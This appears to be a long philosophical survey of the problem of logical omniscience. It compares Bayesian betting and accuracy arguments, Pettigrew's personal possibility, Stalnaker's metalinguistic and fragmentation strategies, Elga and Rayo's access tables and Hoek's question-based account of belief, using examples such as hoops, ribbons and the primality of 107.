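Those who take the model to describe ideal agents need a reason to think that an ideal believer would be omniscient. Bayesians have two arguments for this, each meant to show that someone who is not omniscient does worse than she could have, whatever the world is like.

The betting argument, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, assumes that a person's credences determine what bets are worth to her. Suppose someone has never checked whether 107 is prime and has credence 0.8 that it is. Then a ticket that pays $10 if 107 is prime is worth $8 to her, and she should buy it for anything less and sell it for anything more.

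1. She values a ticket that pays $10 if 107 is prime at $8.
2. Someone offers her $8.50 for such a ticket, so she sells one.
3. Since 107 is prime in every possible world, she has to pay out $10 in every possible world.
4. She therefore loses $1.50 whatever happens.

If her credence had been 1, she would have valued the ticket at $10 and turned the offer down. At any lower credence, there is a price at which she is certain to lose.

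The hoop takes two bets. Suppose the woman with the imprecise ruler has credence 0.7 that the hoop is at most 10 cm across (otherwise it is 11 cm), but only 0.5 that a 32 cm ribbon will reach round it. She would then pay $6.50 for a ticket that pays $10 if the hoop is at most 10 cm across, and she would accept $5.50 for a ticket on which she owes $10 if the ribbon reaches. These are her overall results:

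| | Ribbon reaches | Ribbon falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Hoop at most 10 cm across | −$1 | +$9 |
| Hoop 11 cm across | −$11 | −$1 |

In flat space, only two of the four boxes, top left and bottom right, correspond to possible worlds, and she loses a dollar in both.

James Joyce's accuracy argument (1998) replaces money with distance from the truth. One common measure squares the gap between a credence and the truth value (1 for true, 0 for false). Credence 0.8 in "107 is prime" scores 0.04 in every world, and credence 1 scores a perfect 0. For the hoop, the scores of the two credences, 0.7 and 0.5, add up to 0.34 if both statements are true and 0.74 if both are false. Had she given both statements 0.6, the totals would have been 0.32 and 0.72, so she would have been a little more accurate in every possible world.

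### Would a perfectly rational person be omniscient?

Dogramaci (2018), in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, objects that an accurate attitude need not be rational. If someone who knows of no proof of Fermat's Last Theorem believed it, her belief would be accurate but not rational. Certainty scores better in every possible world, but that doesn't help her, since she can't tell whether to be certain of the theorem or of its negation.

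The standard answer is that the arguments are about ideal rationality. Dogramaci finds two ideas in this phrase and thinks that neither helps. The first is simplification. The theorist ignores limits of memory and time, as a physicist might ignore friction. This makes the theorist's work easier, but convenience is no reason to accept an absurd result as true. The second is perfection, where the ideal person obeys every norm of rationality. She would be omniscient only if some norm required people to carry out every possible calculation, and Dogramaci sees no reason to believe in one. Someone who obeyed "Calculate faster!" to the limit would be an ideally fast calculator, but calculating as fast as possible is no more a standard of rationality than singing as fast as possible or knowing the number of jellybeans in every jar.

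Other critics object that nobody could meet the standard. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents*, an ultra-fast supercomputer would need 20 billion years to check one person's beliefs for consistency. This objection is weaker than it looks, because an unattainable ideal can still be an ideal. The philosopher David Christensen compares rationality with chess. No living person plays ideal chess, yet we can sensibly say that Garry Kasparov falls short of it. Dogramaci replies that a chess player has to move on every turn, whereas a believer can have no opinion. That is fair when no decision depends on the question, but a woman with a hoop and scissors has to cut somewhere, and someone offered a bet may have to accept or refuse it.

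Christensen's other case is harder to dismiss. Cherry and Kelly are both confident that anyone near a grizzly cub in the wild is in danger. Kelly is also confident that she is near one. Neither concludes that Kelly is in danger. Cherry merely lacks information, but Kelly's thinking is badly flawed. Christensen holds that correcting every mistake of this kind would result in logical omniscience.

Dogramaci blocks this step with an idea from Gilbert Harman, who argued in 1986 that a rational person avoids cluttering her mind. It would be pointless, for example, to infer that either birds fly or the moon is cheese. On Dogramaci's version, a person must believe a consequence of what she knows if it is simple or she recognises it as one, and if she is or ought to be interested in it. Kelly ought to be interested in whether she is in danger, but most people have no such interest in Fermat's Last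 Theorem. Declan Smithies, another defender of omniscience, argues that everybody has justification for believing every logical truth. Dogramaci leaves this open, since it would at most permit people to believe them all.

Dogramaci replaces the Bayesian rules with ones that apply to what a person has considered, or should have considered, and is in a position to know. She can't know a remote theorem until she has a proof, but she can follow simple steps. If she can know a statement, her credence in it should be 1. If she can know that P is true only if Q is, her credence in Q should be at least as high as her credence in P. A proof therefore changes what credences she should have, which it cannot do in the classical model.

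In the hoop example, these rules distinguish people whom the classical model treats alike. The pupil who can recite the formula needs only to put 10 cm into it, and she has reason to be interested because she wants a ribbon, so her guess of 20 cm is irrational. The same guess would not be irrational for someone who has never heard of π and has no other way to find the length. The case of 107 is less clear. Showing that it is prime requires trying to divide it by 2, 3, 5 and 7, but no larger primes, because 11 × 11 is more than 107. Each division is easy, but Dogramaci does not define "simple consequence", so it is uncertain whether four in a row would count.

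Interest doesn't entirely remove the problem of long chains either. A mathematician who cares about Goldbach's conjecture more than anything else surely has an interest in the lines that would lead to a proof, if there is one. If that interest made each simple step compulsory in turn, she would be irrational until she had found the whole proof. Dogramaci therefore needs to explain why her interest doesn't make each step compulsory.

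### What is possible for all she has worked out

Pettigrew's *Logical ignorance and logical learning* (2020) accepts the form of the betting and accuracy arguments but changes the set of worlds they apply to. The idea comes from Hacking's *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (2012, first published in 1967). Hacking considers a person who must bet on a remote digit of π. To comply with the Bayesian theory, she would have to compute the digit, even if that cost more than she could win.

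A world is personally possible for someone if nothing she has seen, heard or reasoned out has yet excluded it, even if it is mathematically impossible. Pettigrew argues that whether a choice is irrational depends on these worlds. If only the actual world mattered, anyone who picked the worse of two options would be irrational, even if she could not have known which was worse. Nearly everyone rejects this, because being rational means doing one's best from a limited point of view. A person's point of view is also limited when she has not finished reasoning, so an option is irrational only if some other option is better in every world she has not excluded.

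This means that neither bet loses in every personally possible world. Until the ticket seller has done her divisions, there is a personally possible world in which 107 has a divisor and she keeps the $8.50. For a woman who sees no connection between the width of a hoop and the ribbon round it, all four boxes in the table are possible, including the one in which she wins $9. The accuracy argument fails against her for the same reason. If the hoop is 10 cm across and the ribbon falls short, her credences of 0.7 and 0.5 score 0.34, which is better than the 0.52 she would get with 0.6 for both.

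Pettigrew's agent can also learn from a calculation. Suppose that, of the four boxes, the woman gives credence 0.4 to the one where the hoop is at most 10 cm and the ribbon reaches, 0.3 to the one where it is at most 10 cm and the ribbon falls short, 0.1 to the one where it is 11 cm and the ribbon reaches, and 0.2 to the one where it is 11 cm and the ribbon falls short. She then works out that the ribbon reaches exactly when the hoop is at most 10 cm. This excludes the second and third boxes. Her credences in the other two keep their proportions, so her credence that the ribbon reaches rises from 0.5 to 0.4/0.6, or two thirds.

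Pettigrew doesn't require her to have had a credence for each box, and in that case the answer is less definite. Several ways of filling in the boxes fit credences of 0.7 and 0.5, and depending on which one she uses, her new credence can be anything from 0.625 to 1. (In Daniel Garber's earlier proposal, agents have credences in statements such as "H entails E" and learn those.)

Dogramaci worries about theories of this type, and raises the worry against a similar one by Robbie Williams. If a world counts as open whenever the agent thinks it might be actual, then any strange credence can be excused by saying that she must have thought some strange world was possible. Pettigrew answers with an example about himself. He has proved many times that "if p then q" implies "if not q then not p", and so has excluded every world in which this fails. If some malfunction left him with credence 0.5 in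 that implication, he would be irrational.

The reply works only if there is a fact, independent of a person's credences, about which worlds she has excluded. Pettigrew gives plausible examples but deliberately offers no general account of how people exclude worlds. He can therefore say what the pupil with the ribbon may believe, given the worlds she has excluded, but he cannot say whether learning the formula at school was enough to exclude the worlds in which this particular hoop is 20 cm around.

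Someone who never reasons excludes very little, so Pettigrew's account permits her almost any credences. This may also seem to let lazy people off. Pettigrew answers with a theorem by I. J. Good (1967), which implies that a person should expect free information to leave her decisions at least as good as they were. Suppose the woman with credence 0.8 that 107 is prime can buy the $10 ticket for $7. If she buys it straight away, she expects to gain 0.8 × $10 − $7 = $1. If she does the divisions first, she will buy the ticket only if 107 is prime, so she expects to gain 0.8 × $3 = $2.40. She should therefore do the divisions unless she would pay more than $1.40 to avoid the trouble. The pupil who cuts her ribbon at 20 cm is open to the same criticism if wasting ribbon matters more to her than a few seconds of multiplication.

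For an agent who can reason instantly and at no cost, the same theorem makes omniscience compulsory about logic and mathematics, though not about hoops, which she would still have to go and measure. Pettigrew thus agrees that an ideal agent of this kind would be omniscient. But the conclusion depends on reasoning being free, so it is no criticism of a person for whom reasoning takes time. (Logical induction, a method for giving probabilities to unproved mathematics, relaxes the betting argument differently, by considering only bettors with limited computing power.)

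### Coins and calculators

The classical model works well where Bayesians first used it. Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads 70% of the time, and someone will toss it twenty times. There are two hypotheses and a fixed list of possible results, and anyone who understands the set-up can see how they are related. She can easily meet requirements such as being certain that a toss landed tails if it didn't land heads, or being at least as confident of heads on the first toss as of heads on both of the first two.

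Even here the model may ascribe to her a credence that she doesn't have. If she begins with credence 0.5 in each hypothesis and sees 14 heads, her credence that the coin is biased should rise to about 0.84. Few people could work that out in their heads. This matters to a psychologist who wants to predict what the woman will say, but not to a statistician who wants to know what the tosses support, because the statistician does the arithmetic.

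The idealisation is most harmful when the model is meant to explain reasoning itself. An engineer can ignore friction when calculating how long a stone takes to fall, but not when explaining how brakes work. Similarly, the classical model cannot explain why anyone uses a calculator. Stalnaker, though sympathetic to the model, wrote in 1991 that computation is "unintelligible as an activity of a deductively omniscient agent", in a passage quoted by Klassen and colleagues. He doubted that a logic of knowledge would be much use if it excluded such activities.

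## Is mathematical ignorance about words, or about scattered knowledge?

Despite his doubts about omniscient agents, Stalnaker kept the possible-worlds model and defended it by redescribing the evidence. His metalinguistic strategy treats apparent ignorance of a mathematical truth as ignorance of what a sentence expresses. This deals with explicit omniscience, but much of it returns because the model closes belief under entailment. Stalnaker therefore added fragmentation, the view that one person has several separate belief states and can miss a conclusion because she holds the premises in different ones.

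### What a sentence expresses

Some apparent ignorance of facts is ignorance of words. In an example from Schwarz, a man in a T-shirt says that he doesn't know if it's warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit. He is sure that it's warmer than 10 degrees Celsius, which is the same temperature, so he has no doubts about the weather. He doesn't know which temperature "50 degrees Fahrenheit" refers to.

Stalnaker treats mathematical ignorance the same way. In Soysal's example, Ola seems not to know that 5,801 is prime. In the possible-worlds model this proposition is W, the set of all worlds, and Ola knows it as everyone does. But she doesn't know that the sentence "5,801 is prime" expresses W. That is a contingent fact about a string of symbols, because people could have used the string differently. If "5,801" had been the numeral for the next number up, which is even, the sentence would have been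 false. So the proposition

{w : "5,801 is prime" expresses W in w}

contains some worlds and leaves out others, and Ola's belief state can include worlds of both kinds.

Every mathematical sentence has its own proposition of this kind, so someone can know that "107 is prime" expresses a truth without knowing the same of "5,801 is prime". The three-line proof that everyone believes every mathematical truth still works, but its conclusion no longer matters much, because believing W isn't enough to know a theorem in the sense a teacher cares about. Mathematical mistakes also become possible. A pupil who writes 7 × 8 = 54 believes that "7 × 8 = 54" expresses a truth. Her belief is false, but it would be true if "54" were the numeral for fifty-six, so holding it doesn't commit her to believing everything.

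A common complaint is that ignorance of mathematics doesn't feel like ignorance of meaning. Ola understands every word of "5,801 is prime". Soysal thinks a view of mathematics associated with Rudolf Carnap could answer this complaint, although her own argument doesn't rely on it. On that view, axioms fix the meanings of mathematical words, and mathematicians find out which sentences follow from the axioms. Ola can then know the language, because she knows the axioms, and still not know whether a given sentence follows.

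Another complaint concerns translation. Suppose a French student and an English student each learn that there are infinitely many primes. They seem to have learned the same thing, but on the metalinguistic account one has learned something about a French sentence and the other about an English one. In *Stalnaker on Mathematical Information*, Nuffer (2009) argues that a variant of the logician Alonzo Church's translation objection applies to Stalnaker's account, and that Stalnaker's attempt to avoid it fails.

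Several critics, including Hartry Field, have argued that Stalnaker's strategy doesn't even remove explicit omniscience. They say that anyone who understands arithmetic knows that "197 × 49 = 9,653" means that 197 × 49 = 9,653. Everyone also knows that 197 × 49 = 9,653, since this proposition is W. So anyone who understands the equation should know that it expresses a truth. Stalnaker replies by applying his strategy again. A competent speaker knows that the longer sentence, "'197 × 49 = 9,653' means that 197 × 49 = 9,653", expresses a truth, because every sentence of that form does. But she need not know the proposition it expresses, which is that the equation expresses W. This reply is consistent, but it implies that competent speakers know less about what their own sentences mean than they would suppose.

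### How closure brings the theorems back

In 1984, Stalnaker himself stated a more serious problem, which Soysal calls the closure problem. In her version, Ola is studying a formal system with two axioms and some rules of inference. Suppose "5,801 is prime" is one of its theorems.

1. Ola knows that the first axiom expresses W.
2. She knows that the second axiom expresses W.
3. She knows that the rules preserve this: if the axioms express W, so does any sentence that one can derive from them.
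4. One can derive "5,801 is prime" from the axioms by the rules. Whether fixed rules lead from some strings to another is itself a mathematical matter, so this holds in every world, and Ola knows it.
5. In every world where all of this holds, "5,801 is prime" expresses W. By closure, Ola knows that it does.

The same argument works for every other theorem of the system. Step 4 is the natural one to reject, since Ola surely doesn't know that the sentence is derivable. But the metalinguistic strategy can't account for this ignorance, because the sentence is derivable in every world she leaves open. She may not know that the sentence "'5,801 is prime' is derivable" expresses a truth, but the argument relies only on the fact of derivability.

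Stalnaker accepted that the result was absurd. *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience* (Bjerring and Tang 2023) quotes him on the theorems of a logical system he is familiar with: "But of course I know no such thing." By itself, then, the metalinguistic strategy can explain the ignorance of a child who has never met the axioms, but it implies that a first-year logic student knows every theorem of every system she has been taught.

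### Scissors and ribbon

The woman with the hoop raises a different difficulty, because she can cut the ribbon in the wrong place without saying a word. The strategy allows that she doesn't know whether "the hoop is 10π cm round" expresses a truth. That explains why she hesitates when someone asks her about the circumference, but not why she can't find the right place to cut, since in flat space her belief about the hoop's width is the same as a belief about its circumference.

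Bjerring and Tang report a similar point from Field, who compares two mathematical errors. One person believes that he can trisect a 60-degree angle with a compass and straightedge, and another believes that a certain map needs more than four colours. Neither belief can be true, so the model represents both with the empty set. But the first person gets out a compass and the second gets out coloured pencils. Field doubts that different attitudes to sentences can explain why they act differently.

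Stalnaker replied that "metalinguistic" is a misleading name, since the representations in question need not be linguistic. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* develops the idea with an example from the philosopher Agustín Rayo. A farmer knows how much fencing one side of her square field needs, and at the shop she loads her cart until it holds four times that amount. She does the same for square fields of other sizes, though she may be unable to put the rule into words. Her memory represents the length of one side, and her eyesight represents the fencing in the cart. When the second amount is four times the first, the two representations together carry that information, and she stops loading. Her knowledge of squares consists in the way her actions depend on this information.

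The haberdasher who cuts ribbon all day fits this description well, but the woman who has no idea where to cut shows its limits. She has read 10 cm off the ruler, and she can see the point 31.4 cm along the ribbon. In every flat world where both readings are accurate, a ribbon cut at that point will just fit round the hoop. So she has the information that the haberdasher uses, but she can't act on it. Extending the strategy beyond language therefore turns the problem into one about access to information, which the second part of Stalnaker's defence is meant to explain.

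### Several belief states in one head

David Lewis gave the best-known example of fragmentation in 1982. He used to believe that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east-west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north-south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These can't all be true, and the classical model implies that someone who believes all three believes everything. Lewis proposed that he had two overlapping belief states, or fragments. In one, the street ran east-west and the railway was parallel to it. In the other, the railway ran north-south and the street was parallel to it. The fragments guided him in different situations, and neither contained all three beliefs. Once he had put the fragments together, he concluded that the street and the railway both ran northeast-southwest.

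On Stalnaker's version, a person can be in several stable belief states at once, each of which explains what she does in one kind of situation. Deducing something means combining states, so that she acts on the same information in each kind of situation. This would solve the closure problem if Ola held her knowledge of the two axioms in different belief states, because then no single state would entail the theorem.

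Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, turn the idea into a theory of decision. They start with two people who are trying to complete an English word that has four blanks followed by "MT". One writes in D-R-E-A, while the other can think of nothing. Both know the word "dreamt" and can spell it, and if someone asked whether "dreamt" ends in "mt", both would say yes. So it isn't enough to list the information a person has. One must also say when she can use it, and Elga and Rayo do this with an access table. For the second puzzler, part of the table looks like this:

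| Situation | Probability function | Probability that "dreamt" is an English word with this spelling |
|---|---|---|
| Working on the puzzle, with "dreamt" in mind | P₁ | High |
| Working on the puzzle, without "dreamt" in mind | P₂ | Low |

Each row of a person's table pairs a type of situation with a complete, coherent assignment of probabilities to sets of possible worlds. On their rule, she acts rationally if she chooses the option with the highest expected utility according to the row for her present situation. If her table has only one row, this is the ordinary Bayesian rule.

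Elga and Rayo hold that the puzzler's beliefs belong to the table as a whole, so the low probability in the second row doesn't mean that she doubts that "dreamt" is a word. We may credit her with a set of beliefs and desires if the behaviour they would lead us to expect is close enough to what the table predicts. Juliet, who could recognise the last four digits of Romeo's number but not recall them, would have a table much like the puzzler's.

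Their main example is a problem for ordinary decision theory. Professor Moriarty will set off a bomb unless John Watson solves a hard logic puzzle by noon. Seconds before noon, Watson learns that Moriarty has left the answer on a note within easy reach. Obviously he may look at it. Suppose the puzzle has four possible answers, avoiding the explosion is worth 100 to Watson, and reaching for the note lowers that value by 1. A classical Watson is already certain of the right answer, so answering at once is worth 100 and looking is worth only 99. For a Watson whose current row gives each answer a probability of 0.25, guessing is worth 25 and looking is worth 99.

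Elga and Rayo use the metalinguistic strategy to explain how a coherent row can give 0.25 to a logical truth. The row is about possible worlds, and in some of those worlds, words like "and" and "or" work differently, so a sentence that is a logical truth in our language can be false there.

### Competence without omniscience

Elga and Rayo could have excused Watson more simply by dropping the requirement of coherence. But then he could be more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny, and nobody who understands "and" should be. A better rule would require him to respect only the obvious entailments. This is impossible with a single set of credences because, as with belief, a chain of obvious steps can lead to a conclusion that is not obvious. If his credence never falls at any step, it is at least as high at the end of the chain as at the start.

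Different rows of an access table can respect different entailments. Each row has to respect only the obvious connections among the sentences Watson is attending to in that situation. Watson is logically competent if every obvious connection appears in the rows where he is attending to the relevant sentences, even if no single row contains all of these connections.

Elga and Rayo illustrate this with a bet. For £5, Watson can buy a ticket that pays £100 if the following sentence is true, where S means that it is sunny and W that it is windy:

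((S & ¬W) ∨ S) & (¬(W & S) & ((S & W) ∨ W))

The symbol ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or". At first Watson thinks the sentence may well be true. Then he goes through it piece by piece. The first part, "(S & ¬W) ∨ S", is true exactly when it is sunny. The last part, "(S & W) ∨ W", is true exactly when it is windy. So the whole sentence can be true only if it is both sunny and windy, but the middle part, "¬(W & S)", rules that out. Each time Watson attends to a piece, the facts about how its parts are connected become available to him, and he updates every row of his table on them. By the end, every row gives the sentence probability 0, and he turns the bet down.

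This explains reasoning better than the classical model can, since here Watson gains something by thinking. Egan (2021), in *Comments on Elga and Rayo, "Fragmentation and Logical Omniscience"*, doubts that every row should have to update, since Watson will turn down the bet as long as his current row updates. Elga and Rayo describe this part of their theory as a toy model and concede that a more general version would probably exempt some rows.

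Egan also thinks that everyone he knows would fail Elga and Rayo's test of competence, including some people who are very good at logic. An example that Dogramaci gave Elga and Rayo supports him. A poker player is considering two sentences about the next card, "the card is an ace" and "the card is a heart". She gives them probabilities of 4/52 and 13/52, and gives 1/52 to the ace of hearts. The test then requires her to give exactly 4/52 + 13/52 − 1/52 = 16/52 to "the card is an ace or a heart". Many competent players would need a moment to work that out. Elga and Rayo reply that a realistic account of what is obvious to human beings would be too messy to state in a formula. Egan would prefer a graded test to a pass-or-fail one, which seems sensible given the poker example.

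### Every fragment is closed

A fragment is a set of possible worlds, and a row of an access table is a probability function over possible worlds. Each fragment on its own therefore behaves like a classical agent, with both forms of omniscience. So fragmentation can help explain mathematical ignorance only where a person would need to combine two or more fragments to reach a conclusion.

Joe's mistake about being free on Wednesday is such a case, and Mandy's guess about Michigan may be another. Fragmentation doesn't help explain ignorance of pure mathematical truths, because W has probability 1 in every row, so the metalinguistic strategy has to explain it alone. Fragmentation hardly helps with Chip either. In any row where his card code is 107, the code is also prime, and he can hardly wonder whether 107 is prime without having the number in mind.

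The circle case has only one premise, which in flat space is the same proposition as the conclusion, so both have the same probability in every row. A defender of fragmentation can still say that the woman has access to this one piece of information when she tells people the width or picks out a box, but not when she has to cut ribbon. That may be a fair description if she simply stares at the ribbon.

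It doesn't fit the pupil who cuts at twice the width. She cuts 20 cm for a 10 cm hoop and presumably would cut 30 cm for a 15 cm hoop, so she is using the width as she cuts. In flat space, 20 cm is the right length for a hoop about 6.4 cm across. So the row that guides her cutting must give a high probability to a width of 6.4 cm when she has just read 10 cm off the ruler, and to a width of about 9.5 cm when she has just read 15 cm. Or it could give a high probability to worlds in which space is so strongly curved that the hoop is exactly twice as far round as across, like the equator of a globe measured along the surface. Either row would predict where she cuts, but there is no other reason to think she has either opinion.

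Egan has a general worry of this kind about access tables. One can always pair situations with probability functions to match what a person does, usually in many ways. Without further constraints, the table may only redescribe her behaviour in a complicated way instead of explaining it. Elga and Rayo, aware of this danger, require the situations in a table to be broad enough that the table describes the person's behaviour reasonably systematically. This requirement would exclude a separate row for every mistake. But then the pupil's doubling, which is perfectly systematic, needs some other explanation.

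Their rule for choices is also too lenient on her. Under that rule, cutting at 20 cm is rational if a row makes that the best length. Egan notes that people can go wrong by failing to use the right information. In his example, a father who has promised to collect his children from school keeps working because the promise has slipped his mind. He may be making the best choice given what he is thinking about, but he ought to be thinking about his children. Likewise, the pupil ought to use the formula for the circumference, since she can recite it.

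Even Lewis's own example is less clear given that each fragment is closed. As *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* points out, the fragment on which the street runs east-west and the railway is parallel to it entails that the railway doesn't run north-south. Since fragments guide action, there should be situations in which Lewis acted on that conclusion. Perhaps he would have pointed along the street if someone on Nassau Street had asked him which way the railway ran. But another person could hold the same three beliefs and never have been disposed to do this, because he had never drawn the conclusion, and Lewis's model can't represent such a person.

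### With all the premises in one place

Soysal argues that Ola's ignorance need not involve fragmentation. Suppose Ola's only task is to find out whether a certain sentence is a theorem. She writes down both axioms and all the rules, and explains that she is looking for a proof because she knows that any sentence with a proof is true. Everything she needs is on the page and guides her search. We would ordinarily say that she knows all of it in this one context. The puzzler, by contrast, couldn't recall the word "dreamt" when she needed it. Soysal therefore thinks it ad hoc to insist that Ola must be fragmented simply because she hasn't found the proof.

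Stalnaker and Daniel Greco, another defender of fragmentation, reply that knowledge of what sentences express is itself fragmented. This would protect the theory only if Ola's knowledge of the axioms and the rules never came together in any fragment. Bjerring and Tang show how little has to come together for the trouble to return. Consider someone who knows the following, all in one fragment:

- "It rains" expresses a truth.
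- "If it rains, then AC Milan's game will be canceled" expresses a truth.
- Whenever "A" and "If A, then B" both express truths, so does "B".

"AC Milan's game will be canceled" also expresses a truth in every possible world where these three things hold. The person therefore knows this in the same fragment and can use the new sentence as a premise for the next step. The same reasoning covers every later step, so she knows everything she could derive from her premises by the rules she knows, however long the derivation. Bjerring and Tang call this local omniscience. It means that she knows some extremely complicated conclusions even if she starts with only two premises and a few basic rules.

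One way out is to suppose that people's knowledge is so fragmented that they never hold even a few premises and rules together. Bjerring and Tang know of nothing in cognitive science that supports this. Elga and Rayo could answer that access tables are not meant to map directly onto mental representations. But extreme fragmentation would also undermine the competence they want to preserve. Even if a person knew that "Rome is hot" and "If Rome is hot, there are many fountains in Rome" are both true, we would have no grounds for expecting her to accept that there are many fountains in Rome.

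Another reply is that someone can know a rule in general without recognising a particular case of it. This does happen when people construct formal proofs, but usually because they can't make out the structure of a long formula. Bjerring and Tang specify that their agent understands all the sentences involved, so that explanation doesn't apply to her.

Elga and Rayo have a more specific defence, which is that a row has to respect only the obvious connections among sentences the agent is attending to, and she may not be attending to the next sentence in the derivation. Bjerring and Tang answer with a case in which she has all the parts in mind. From "S₁" and "S₂" she infers "S₁ & S₂", and from this and "S₂" she infers "S₂ & (S₁ & S₂)". It is hard to see why the second conclusion should escape her attention if the first didn't. This answer isn't decisive, since she can't attend to every sentence,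 and Elga and Rayo never claimed to say exactly where her attention stops. But attention makes no difference if she knows the general rule, because the rule and each of its applications are then true in every world that her fragment leaves open. Elga and Rayo would have to deny that anyone ever has the general rule in a fragment, although logic students learn such rules in their first year.

Elga and Rayo may be able to deny this without denying that students know the rule. They already face a similar problem with Gottlob Frege, who believed that every concept has an extension (roughly, a set of the things that fall under it). That belief is mathematically false, so it has probability 0 in every row, but they still credit Frege with it because his table as a whole predicts that he would assert it and draw inferences from it. They could likewise credit a student with the general rule even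 though no row contains it. Bjerring and Tang accept that one can't always read a person's beliefs off the rows, but they assume that one can for the sake of their argument. The drawback of Elga and Rayo's defence is that the row for a student working on a proof leaves out the very rule she is consciously applying.

Schwarz finds fragmentation promising for cases like the overlooked checkmate, but he calls it "a crude simplification". He knows of no fragmentation model that accounts for players who can combine two or three facts but not seven or eight. Suppose a player can combine any three of eight facts but never all eight. If each trio has its own fragment, she needs 56 fragments. The theory doesn't explain why her limit is three, or why a stronger player's limit is higher. She would also have to see every consequence of each trio, however difficult.

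Schwarz suspects that the difficulty is usually in retrieving information in the form a task requires. A person may have stored it in another form that is hard to convert, or in a place where she won't think to look. This fits the case of the woman with the hoop better than fragmentation does. She gets a number from the ruler but has no method for turning it into a place on the ribbon.

Stalnaker came to accept part of this criticism. In 2021 he described a simple machine that takes in two whole numbers. One component registers whether the first number is odd or even, and another does the same for the second. Together, the components have the information whether the sum is odd or even, but the machine can't act on it without a third component that compares the other two. That is a case of fragmentation, and adding the third component corresponds to a deduction. But Stalnaker observed that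 the machine also has the information whether each number is prime. It can't act on that information either, even though each item sits in a single component and there is nothing to bring together. To use it, the machine would need further components that do the computing. If 5,801 is one of the inputs, the machine is in much the same position as Ola, whose ignorance fragmentation was supposed to explain. Soysal draws the same lesson for mathematics in general, and combines the metalinguistic strategy with a requirement that a believer be able to compute the answer.

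## Does it help to tie beliefs to questions or topics?

Fragmentation splits one believer into several, each still omniscient. Another approach keeps a single believer but distinguishes her beliefs more finely, by treating each one as an answer to a particular question. Juliet knew whose number ends in 6300, but she couldn't give the last four digits of Romeo's number. The answers to these two questions carry the same information, that Romeo's number ends in 6300. If a belief includes the question it answers, Juliet can have one of these beliefs without the other.

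Stalnaker considered this idea in 1991 and gave it up. He could see how it would describe people who staff information booths, but not how answers to questions could guide action in general. Seth Yalcin, Alejandro Pérez Carballo and others have since revived it, and Hoek has added an account of action. Ordinary talk about belief gives the idea some support. Suppose Tom is the puzzler who could spell "dreamt" but couldn't think of it. The sentence "Tom knows that 'dreamt' ends in MT" sounds true with the stress on "MT" but false with the stress on "dreamt", because stressing "dreamt" suggests that he could come up with the word.

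### Questions, answers and their parts

On this approach, a question is a partition of the possible worlds into cells, one for each complete answer. For the question "What is the date?", two worlds are in the same cell when they have the same date. A partial answer, such as "some day in March", is compatible with more than one cell.

For Hoek, the content of a belief is a question paired with an answer to it. "Paul is going to Paris next week" answers both "When is Paul going to Paris?" and "Where is Paul going next week?", so it can express two different beliefs, one for each question.

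One question is part of another if every complete answer to the larger one settles the smaller one. For example, "What month is it?" is part of "What is the date?". An answer to the larger question contains any answer to the smaller one that it entails. Hoek's main rule is that people who believe an answer also believe the answers it contains. Someone who believes, in answer to the question about the date, that it is 13 March also believes that it is March. She need not believe consequences that answer questions that aren't part of the original one. For example, "the wall is blue" entails "either the wall is blue or there is something wrong with the lights", but only the second statement is about the lights.

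This solves the puzzle about closure. Someone who believes a conjunction still believes each half without further effort, because the halves are parts of it. But when P entails Q, believing P is no longer always the same as believing "P and Q", because Q may raise a further question. So believing P doesn't automatically mean believing its more remote consequences.

Another rule is that any view a person has on a large question must include whatever she believes about its parts. For example, someone who can't decide whether Beth lives at 22 Broad Street or 22 High Street can't be sure that Beth lives on Broad Street. Finally, nobody believes an answer that rules out every cell of its question.

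These rules allow some inconsistency. A person might believe that Hob is taller than Nob, that Nob is taller than Cob, and that Cob is taller than Hob. Each belief answers a question about two people's heights. Any two of these questions have one person in common, and the beliefs don't disagree about that person's height. Hoek compares the result to an Escher drawing, in which each small region makes sense but the whole does not. The rules do exclude blatant conflicts, such as believing that Jill is over 21 while believing that Jane and Jill are both under 18.

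### How an answer guides a choice

Hoek says that a choice raises a question when each complete answer to the question fixes the outcome of every option. If someone is choosing a wine to go with dinner, and only the match matters, her choice raises the question of what is for dinner. According to his belief-action principle, a belief guides only the choices that raise its question. In those choices, the person avoids an option if some other option does better in every case where her belief is true.

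The rule about parts follows from this principle. Suppose someone believes that it is 13 March, in answer to "What is the date?", and faces a choice whose outcome depends only on the month.

1. The date settles the month, so it also settles the outcome of each option. The choice therefore raises the question about the date.
2. Her belief about the date guides the choice, and she avoids options that do worse on 13 March.
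3. Since only the month matters, these include every option that does worse in March.
4. She acts just as if she believed that it is March. By the Duck Principle, on which someone with all the dispositions of a belief has the belief, she does believe it.

The principle also explains what Mandy did. The quality of her answer about murders in Michigan depends on the number in Michigan, which the number in Detroit doesn't settle, so her belief about Detroit doesn't guide her answer. The two questions share no part except a trivial one that every question has, and she can believe that Detroit had over 200 murders without believing that Michigan did.

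When someone mentions Detroit, Mandy considers the larger question of how many murders there were in Detroit and how many in the whole state. Her view on this question has to include her belief about Detroit, which rules out a total of 200 or fewer for Michigan, so she now also believes that Michigan had more than 200. She has learned no new fact about crime. Hoek models her deduction as adopting a trivially true answer to the larger question, which rules nothing out but links her two beliefs. The model also predicts that the link will last. If Mandy later hears that Detroit had 300 murders, she should raise her figure for Michigan without having to think about it again.

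The puzzle about Jack, Kate and George also fits well. The picture people form from the premises does not separate the worlds where Kate is married from those where she isn't. As soon as they ask whether she is married, the answer to the puzzle is part of what they believe. Hoek suggests that most people either don't think of asking or assume it would be pointless because nobody has told them the answer. He grants that other deductions, such as proofs by contradiction, require more than new questions.

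### The hoop and the eggs

In flat space, the hoop has the same diameter in two worlds exactly when it has the same circumference in both. "What is the diameter?" and "What is the circumference?" therefore divide the worlds in the same way, so if a question is a partition, they are the same question. "10 cm across" and "10π cm round" pick out the same cell of it. The woman who has measured her hoop has thus already answered the question of how long to cut the ribbon, and Hoek's principle predicts that she will cut it at 31.4 cm, which is also the classical result. The pupil who cuts at 20 cm is even harder to describe, because if she believes that the hoop is 10 cm across and 20 cm round, she has two incompatible answers to one question, which the theory forbids.

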